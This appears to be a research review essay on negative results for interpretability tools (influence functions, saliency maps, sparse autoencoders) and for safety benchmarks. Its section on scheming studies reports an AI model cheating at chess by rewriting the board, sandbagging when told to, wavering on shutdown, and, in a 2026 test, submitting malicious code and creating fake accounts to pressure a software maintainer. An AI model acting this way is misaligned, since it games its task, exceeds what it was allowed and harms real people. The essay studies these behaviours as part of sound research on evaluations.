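For example, a model that estimates the mean of 0, 1 and 5 by minimising $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$ gives an estimate of 2. For the data point 5, the gradient is −3 and $H$ is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the estimate by 1. Removing it actually lowers the estimate by 1.5, to 0.5. With a hundred copies of each number, the predicted effect of removing a single 5 is −0.01000 and the true effect is −0.01003.

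The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. Deep networks usually violate both assumptions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and their accuracy also depended on the training settings and the test example.

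Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 with *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, which traced the disagreement with retraining to five sources. One is that a retrained network starts afresh, while the formula starts from the trained network. They argued that influence functions instead closely approximate how the trained model would respond if it were pushed to fit one example less well while its weights and other predictions were kept close to what they were. In 2023 Epifano and colleagues revisited the earlier experiments and concluded that the validation procedures may have caused the apparent fragility of influence functions.

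Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer looking for mislabelled examples can use the quantity that Bae and colleagues describe. But a regulator who asks how a model would have turned out without a certain document is asking about retraining, so the finding of Basu and colleagues still matters.

Retraining is also a noisy standard of comparison. Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds will differ, often by more than the effect of one example. Suppose that the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the random seeds add independent noise with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If the researchers average $k$ retrainings per example, even a perfect method can reach a correlation of only

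$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2/k}}.$$

With $\tau = 2\sigma$, a perfect attribution method would reach a correlation of 0.45 with one retraining and 0.89 with 16. A critic who reports a correlation of 0.4 from single retrainings may therefore have tested a nearly perfect method.

### What a sound negative result needs

Critics have to make sure their code correctly implements the method people use. Reproducing a few published pictures may not be enough, since a Guided Backprop map can look convincing even if the code is wrong. A better check is to run the code on a network small enough to work out the attributions by hand, like the one with two weights above. Critics should also publish their code, as Adebayo and colleagues did, so that others can check it.

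A good method must also be able to pass the test. If a sound method could easily fail, a failure is mostly evidence about the test. Critics can check this by including a case with a known answer, such as the espresso and the baboon. They should also include a few methods that are certainly useless. An edge detector fails the weight randomisation test, as it should, but random noise passes, so a failure on that test is more informative than a pass. When a test compares methods with the results of retraining, repeating the retraining shows how high a perfect method could score.

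The number of images a critic needs depends on the claim. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a method never misleads, but showing that it usually misleads requires many images, preferably chosen before the critic sees the maps. Small samples can also make a method look better than it is. If a method misleads on 10 per cent of images, a researcher who checks ten images has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no failures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* averaged one of its similarity scores over ten samples, whereas Binder and colleagues used 1,000 images for their main comparison.

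Defenders of a tool have to meet these requirements too. Yona and Greenfeld used tests with known answers but relied mostly on examples. Binder and colleagues had a large sample, but their occlusion test has no known answer, and it favoured a method that some of them had invented. They may still be right, but an independent replication would be useful.

### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

The original experiments on saliency maps are now mainly of historical interest, since much current safety research concerns language models, but the theorem still applies to any complete and linear method, however large the model. The practical question is whether attributions help people predict what a model will do. *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, summarised several studies from 2020 to 2022 that tested this for some inputs. In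 these studies, some methods usually failed and others succeeded only occasionally.

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions to study how training examples affect language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A year later, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They suggested this was partly because a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If so, approximating the parameters more accurately would not be enough to make the method work.

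In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which uses attribution to trace how a model's internal features contribute to its next word. They tested their explanations by suppressing or activating features and checking whether the output changed as expected. These tests make it harder to mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one. But they reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A developer in 2026 can reasonably use attributions to decide what to test next, but should not treat one as evidence that a model is safe until an intervention or a direct test has confirmed it.

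## Sparse autoencoders: negative results followed from preprint to publication

Since early 2025, researchers have published several negative results about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that represent a language model's activations as a few active features. Some of these papers changed between the preprint and the conference version, so readers can compare the original claims with the final ones.

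### How an SAE works and how researchers grade it

At each layer, a language model represents a token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector $x$ of a few thousand numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits more concepts into this vector than it has dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them at a time. An SAE is meant to recover those directions. It computes

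$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ sets negative numbers, and sometimes small positive ones, to zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. An SAE might have 73,728 latents for a vector of 2,304 numbers, with 160 of them active on an average token. The standard training loss is

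$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right].$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing $x$, the second penalises latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some newer designs, such as TopK and BatchTopK, drop the second term and keep only the strongest latents.

This loss does not depend on what the latents mean. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "red" and "ball", and the two usually occur together. An SAE with one latent for each direction has a total activity of 2 on a red ball. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The loss therefore favours a "red ball" latent even though the model has two separate concepts.

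Researchers usually report the quality of reconstruction as explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average vector. They measure sparsity by L0, the average number of active latents per token. To get an automated interpretability score, they have a language model read passages that activate a latent and write a description of it. A second model then uses the description to guess which other passages activate the latent. In sparse probing, researchers pick the one or few latents that best separate, say, positive from negative reviews, and train a simple classifier on them. If a single latent is enough, it probably corresponds to something like sentiment.

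### Randomising the language model

The weight randomisation test for saliency maps can be adapted for SAEs. Researchers randomise a language model's weights, train a new SAE on its activations, and check whether the SAE's scores fall. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer model, and the interpretability scores fell. Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They posted the results in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

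They compared each trained model with three random ones. For the first, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. The second was the same except that it kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. The third was Pythia before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated.

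For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write the descriptions and make the guesses. The score was the probability that the guesser ranked a true example of the latent's activity above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. On the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the random versions scored visibly worse.

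An SAE can find interpretable latents in a random network because the network still gives a word much the same vector each time it appears. One latent from a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". To measure how narrow such latents are, Heap and colleagues took the share $p_t$ of a latent's activity that falls on each token $t$ and computed the entropy

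$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had latents that were both spread over many tokens and well described. So the SAEs found something in trained models that was missing from random ones, but the average interpretability score did not show it.

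The preprint concluded that latents from random models are "approximately equally interpretable" to those from trained ones, as measured by the automated score. It added that interpretable latents need not reveal how a model computes. ICLR published the work in 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The published version claims that the scores are similar only "in many settings", and says that high averages "do not, by themselves, guarantee" that an SAE has found learned features. It calls the usual measures useful but insufficient, and recommends that researchers routinely compare against randomised models.

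The ICLR version adds experiments, most of which address obvious objections. SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results, so too little training did not explain the findings. A second method of scoring descriptions showed the same overlap. Five random seeds gave a measure of uncertainty, but only for the smallest model. A plot of entropy against score for individual latents showed the difference that was not visible in the averages.

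Neither version explains the new title and narrower claims. ICLR's reviewers may have asked for them, or the authors may have changed their minds after reading their own entropy plots. The revision history on OpenReview could show which changes were already in the paper when the authors submitted it in September 2025, and the reviewers cannot have caused those.

The change made the paper more accurate, whoever prompted it. The experiment found that a score gives similar results for trained and random models, which is a fault in the score. As Heap and colleagues point out, even a random network does something to its input, so an SAE trained on one might be describing it correctly. The paper is therefore a poor example of a conference weakening a sound negative result. The stronger reading still appears elsewhere. The newsletter post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are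 still promising* lists the paper among the reasons for losing faith in SAEs and says the method "seemed to work just as well" on random models. It adds that not all of the paper's results are negative.

### Randomising the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They began with artificial data, so that they knew which directions an SAE should recover. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They counted a direction as recovered if one of the SAE's latents had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

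When all the directions were equally common, two popular SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, they explained 71 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 297 directions (9 per cent) and JumpReLU 225 (7 per cent), nearly all among the most common.

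It is unclear how well any SAE could do on this data. An encoder must infer which directions are active from how strongly each one overlaps with $x$. The overlap is about 1 for an active direction of strength 1. For an inactive direction it averages 0, but with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$, because 3,200 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 100 dimensions. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions (1.3 per cent) will therefore overlap with $x$ by more than 1. In the test with equally common directions, even an SAE that started from the right answer would have difficulty identifying the 20 active ones.

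The abstract ICML lists for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the 7 to 9 per cent recovery for three of four designs. The fourth, TopK, did better, which suggests that the task is not hopeless. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because on real activations TopK SAEs were no further ahead of random baselines than the other designs. But the other designs' low recovery could also be an artefact of that data.

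For real activations, they used two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and built three baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each latent.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and fixed. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

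They added a test of causal editing to the usual measures. For example, they changed the latents for "Paris" so that the model would place the city in Japan, and checked whether it still said that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The fuller results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma are less even:

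| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The headline figures for probing and editing come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing but does much worse on editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. The gap on editing is also larger than it looks, because an edit that changes nothing scores $\tfrac12(0 + 1) = 0.5$ by never altering the intended fact and always preserving the others. The Frozen Decoder scores only slightly higher, at 0.554. At layer 19 of the same model, every version, including the trained one, scores between 0.49 and 0.51, so a tie there is little evidence about SAEs.

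The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A limit of 0.8 on cosine similarity lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept, but turning it 37 degrees towards the concept raises this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that the Soft-Frozen Decoder can represent an arbitrary concept is below $10^{-315}$. However, their calculation requires the latent to match the concept's direction exactly, and a partial match may be good enough for editing. They partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3. The editing score then fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

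Korznikov and colleagues tried two ways of drawing the Frozen Decoder's random directions and reported the better one, which matches the covariance of the real activations. With directions drawn uniformly, the Frozen Decoder's probing score was 0.669, significantly below the trained SAE's.

In the paper's own significance tests, based on three training runs per version, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The comparison behind the headline probing figure was not significant, but with only three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the trained SAE's advantage runs from about −0.02 to +0.08, which does not rule out a useful advantage.

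A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts, because a crippled SAE can score nearly as high. The results do not support the view that SAEs learn nothing. The abstract's criticism also shifted from SAEs to the metrics used to evaluate them, as it did with Heap and colleagues. The February 2026 preprint concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", while the ICML abstract concludes that current measures are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The reason for the change isn't public.

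### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the measures directly. He audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, starting with random noise. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single runs have to differ by about

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.9\,s$$

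before a reader can be 95 per cent confident that the SAEs differ. For probing with one latent this comes to 0.035, more than the gap of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their best baseline. For automated interpretability the threshold is 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. These thresholds cover only the noise in the test. SAEs trained from different seeds also differ from one another, which makes small gaps even harder to interpret.

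Two of the tests have worse problems. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example that all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents linked to gender. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one profession damages the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for other professions. When Chanin switched off 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that untrained SAEs are better than trained ones. He recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

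Researchers mostly use these benchmarks to choose between similar SAEs. Chanin tested how well they do this by training four variants of one design from three random seeds each. On probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. Only 7 of the 34 measures distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measure reconstruction, which the SAE is already trained to optimise.

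Chanin also used artificial data, but included a perfect SAE built from the true directions. The experiment with 3,200 directions needed this control to show what score a correct answer would get. The most reliable test he found was a version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of 5.

Developers who promote a new SAE for a 0.02 gain on the smaller probing test have shown very little, as have critics who report a tie on it. Both would do better to use more datasets and several training runs.

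### Comparisons with simpler methods

The 113 datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether SAEs help people build classifiers. It concentrated on conditions in which SAEs ought to have an advantage, such as scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE-based classifiers sometimes won on single datasets, but adding SAEs to the ordinary methods a researcher could choose from did not consistently improve results. This is a good comparison because it credits SAEs whenever they add something to the ordinary methods.

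AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the benchmark combined the three grades into one score. On two Gemma models, steering with SAEs averaged about 0.17, asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.89, and ReFT-r1, a method the paper introduced, scored 0.54.

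Part of the SAEs' poor result may come from choosing the wrong latents. A latent that activates on text about a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce such text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied later in 2025 with *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They filtered out latents that had little effect on the output, and steering scores improved two- to threefold. Even tripling the SAEs' score of 0.17 would leave them well behind prompting, though close to ReFT-r1.

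Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. In a March 2025 blog post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, did better than classifiers built from SAE latents. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

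Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find the one correct list of a model's concepts. Adding some latents from a large SAE to a smaller one reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed information. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". With 2,304 latents, the second SAE explained just over half of the variance in the first's 49,152 directions. No SAE size is therefore obviously right, since small SAEs leave concepts out and large ones have latents that can be split further. This matters more to someone who wants a complete inventory of what a model represents than to someone who only wants a useful latent.

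### The defence

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a position paper and the best-known defence of SAEs, accepts most of these results. It distinguishes acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent can collect labelled examples and train a probe. An SAE, trained without labels, has to represent everything at once and will usually perform worse than the probe. But a researcher who doesn't know what to look for has no labels to train a probe on, and an SAE can supply a list of candidate concepts.

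In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues had already applied this idea to questions such as why some headlines get more clicks. Their method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects latents that predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Researchers can then test each description as a hypothesis on new headlines. On real data the method found about twice as many statistically significant patterns as the methods they compared it with.

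The distinction explains the results on probing, steering and harmful prompts well, but it explains the others less well. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on tasks closer to discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and faulty labels in datasets. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without SAEs then achieved similar results.

The defence is also more convincing for social science than for AI safety. A researcher who studies headlines needs a latent to track something in the text, whether or not the language model learned it. A latent that only responds to the word "shocking" could be valuable. A safety auditor wants to know what the model has learned, and Heap and colleagues showed that well-described latents also turn up in models that have learned nothing.

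An auditor can check each false lead, for instance by changing the latent and watching what the model does, but omissions are harder to deal with. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the SAEs found the most common directions but missed nearly all the rare ones. If real models are similar, an SAE could easily miss a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations, and an auditor who finds nothing suspicious among the latents has learned little about whether the model has that behaviour.

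### Publication histories

The table lists the seven negative results, with the delay counted from the first preprint or post to the month of the conference.

| Work | First release | Venue | Delay | What it offered besides the negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | January 2025 | ICML 2025 | 6 months | A benchmark and an alternative method |
| Heap and colleagues | January 2025 | ICLR 2026 | 15 months | Neither, but a recommended control |
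| Leask and colleagues | February 2025 | ICLR 2025 | 2 months | Neither, but two techniques for analysing SAEs |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | ICML 2025 | 5 months | No new method, but a test suite that SAEBench later adopted |
| Smith and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | Blog post only | – | Neither |
| Korznikov and colleagues | February 2026 | ICML 2026 | 5 months | No new method, but three reusable baselines |
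| Chanin | May 2026 | ICML 2026 | 2 months | Neither, but advice on which existing tests to use |

It is unclear from ICML's listings whether the two 2026 papers were accepted to the main conference or to a workshop, where acceptance is usually easier. The other four papers clearly passed main-conference review, and only one of them, AxBench, introduced a new method. Negative results can evidently be accepted without an alternative method, even though some reviewers insist on one.

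Most of the delays reflect the conference calendar. Leask and colleagues posted their preprint after ICLR had accepted the paper, so the two months between preprint and publication don't include the review. Heap and colleagues' paper is the exception, since both ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025 took place between the preprint and the ICLR version. One of those conferences may have rejected it, or the authors may have spent the time on the extra experiments. The blog post was the second in a series of progress updates by the team, and there is no sign that anyone submitted it to a conference, though it could in principle be a case of displacement. Later papers on SAEs routinely cite the post, so it is not hard to find.

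Some of these papers easily meet the demand for an alternative, because when a tool loses to a baseline, researchers can use the baseline instead. Readers of Kantamneni and colleagues can switch to ordinary probes, which work well. The demand has more force against Heap and colleagues or Leask and colleagues, who offered no better way to break a model into concepts. ICLR still accepted both papers. But both gave other researchers something to reuse, as the saliency sanity checks did, and this may have satisfied reviewers who would have rejected a bare report of failure. The only work in the table that offered nothing of the kind is the blog post, which did not go through peer review.

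A larger problem is that the table may leave out similar critiques that conferences rejected. These seven papers are well known, and acceptance by a conference helps make a paper well known. The seven are also not independent, since Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, co-authored three of them. Reviewers may be more receptive to a critique from people who helped develop the tool than to the same critique from a stranger. SAEs were also among the most fashionable tools in the field when these papers came out, so reviewers had little reason to doubt that a failure mattered. A paper that finds a similar fault in a tool few reviewers have used may be harder to get accepted.

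## Evaluations: papers showing that safety measurements mislead

Developers also use evaluations to judge models by their behaviour, which avoids the difficulty of interpreting their internals. But a test can give precise, repeatable scores while measuring something other than the property it is named after.

A test has construct validity if it measures the property people use it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines the construct validity of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about that property. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

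TruthfulQA is a safety benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. In one version, the model picks the true answer from a list. A model that has learned the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis gets the question wrong without being dishonest, while a model that knows better gets it right even if it would lie to a customer about a refund. TruthfulQA could therefore be a good measure of whether a model repeats popular errors but a poor measure of honesty. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers commonly use it in experiments on deception.

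*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standard checks from psychology to language models. Different tests of the same property should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity).

### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren and colleagues ran the second check on a large set of safety benchmarks. They first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This score was the first principal component of the results, the weighted combination that varies most from model to model, and it accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

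$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1. These are some of the results, scored so that higher always means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
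| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

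For TruthfulQA, a correlation of 0.812 across 26 models means that the squared differences in rank add up to about 550, or 21 per model, so a typical model's two ranks are four or five places apart.

Ren and colleagues compare such figures with the average correlation between two capability tests, which was 0.675. That comparison slightly overstates how much TruthfulQA resembles a capability test, because a single test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test. A better comparison is with the typical correlation between one of the 12 tests and the combined score, which is about $\sqrt{0.708} = 0.84$. TruthfulQA's correlation is close to that, so it still behaves much like a thirteenth capability test. With 26 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0.60 to 0.92, and it should be wider because several of the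 models come from the same families.

Suppose a developer's new model is more capable than the old one and scores ten points higher on TruthfulQA. The correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores suggests that a rise like this would have happened without any work on safety. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

TruthfulQA may still measure truthfulness despite the correlation, because more capable models may really repeat fewer myths, and then any valid test of this would correlate with capability. The benchmark may also still be useful for comparing models at a fixed level of capability. If a developer retrains a model with a new method, and its TruthfulQA score improves while its scores on the 12 capability tests stay the same, greater capability is a poor explanation for the improvement. Ren and colleagues reply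 that researchers tend to abandon such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee a good benchmark. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero, just as random noise passes the weight randomisation test for saliency maps. A strong negative correlation isn't necessarily a fault. Scores on the biosecurity test correlate with capability even more strongly than TruthfulQA scores do, but they fall as capability rises, so a developer cannot raise the score simply by building a more capable model.

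Ren and colleagues' clearest example of a misleading measure concerns calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One model is always 80 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time. Another is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, for which lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to a term that depends on accuracy:

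$$(0.9-0.8)^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.10, \qquad (0.6-0.6)^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24.$$

The badly calibrated model scores better because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for a measure of calibration error alone. Here the critics could recommend an existing measure as a replacement. They had no replacement for TruthfulQA, but they gave other researchers a procedure for checking any new benchmark.

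NeurIPS published *Safetywashing* in its 2024 Datasets and Benchmarks track. The models it covers are now very outdated, and the correlations may be different for 2026 models. Ren and colleagues recommend reassessing benchmarks regularly as training methods change.

### What benchmark authors check

While Ren and colleagues tested the scores, Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark creators justify their benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six machine learning and language conferences. After a keyword search and automatic screening, 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark.

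Of these papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested, as is common with concepts like harmlessness. Only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers had accepted all of these papers. Conferences have therefore published many benchmarks without evidence that they measure what they claim to, which makes it hard to justify requiring a critic of one of them to supply a better one.

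The percentages are less exact than they look. Two experts independently reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement, on a version of kappa that assumes people guess evenly among the options, was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing 76 per cent of the time. If both experts make mistakes independently and equally often, each gets about one answer in seven wrong. Random mistakes on that scale would hardly change a figure near 50 per cent, but they could produce most of a figure like 16 per cent. (The experts probably did better than average on that item, since it is fairly easy to see whether a paper reports a statistical test.)

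Bean and colleagues also studied what authors reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never discuss validity. Only 8.1 per cent of the benchmarks, roughly 36, were about alignment. The review is therefore good evidence of lax habits in the field but weak evidence against any particular safety benchmark. It appeared in the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2025 and includes eight recommendations and a checklist for benchmark designers.

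### Studies of scheming

Some evaluations look for scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argued that this research repeats the mistakes of 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. After Terrace published this negative result, funders withdrew.

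Summerfield and colleagues criticise some safety evaluations for anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They treated this as a warning that models could hide their abilities, but one would expect the same result from a model that follows instructions. In another study, models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as frequent cheating, while DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent. However, the researchers also defined unexpected moves as hacks, and these might just have been bad moves.

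Other experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to complete a task at all costs and to shut itself down. If the model wavers, the researchers may report that it resists being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model an equally contradictory request about desserts. If it wavered just as often, the menacing shutdown scenario would have had no effect on the result.

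They did not run that experiment or any other. Their critique weakens the existing evidence for scheming but does not show that models don't scheme, and they say they take the risk seriously. They illustrate each fault with examples instead of counting how many studies have it, even though their paper warns against anecdotes.

More recent evidence has weakened their objection that troubling behaviour appears in contrived stories and may not occur elsewhere. In 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model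 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had written blackmail or sabotage into the exercise. Whether this was scheming is debatable, because the model was pursuing the goal the testers had set.

Summerfield and colleagues noted that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies they discussed had been formally peer reviewed. They first released their own critique as a preprint, also without peer review.

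### A separate track for evaluations

At NeurIPS, researchers who criticize measurements can submit to what is now the Evaluations & Datasets track, which has its own review form. One of the track's eight contribution types covers replications, audits and stress tests of evaluations. In its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), NeurIPS tells reviewers of this type that "Negative results are valuable when rigorously supported", and asks them to check that a negative result is deep and carefully controlled. Exposing a failure counts as original, and the finding doesn't have to be surprising, as it does for the main track's Negative Results type.

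NeurIPS assigns one negative result on health AI to this track, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, by Gu and colleagues. They stress-tested leading models on medical benchmarks and found that the models could often answer questions about an image even with the image removed.

As written, the track's guidelines give critics of evaluations a better route to publication than critics of interpretability methods have. But the guidelines do not explicitly excuse authors from offering a fix, and reviewers still consider whether others will use or build on the work. Some critics of interpretability could also use the track. For example, Heap and colleagues' finding that a score for SAEs barely distinguishes trained models from random ones is an audit of an evaluation. A proof that an attribution method cannot answer a certain question, though, would probably have to go to the main track.

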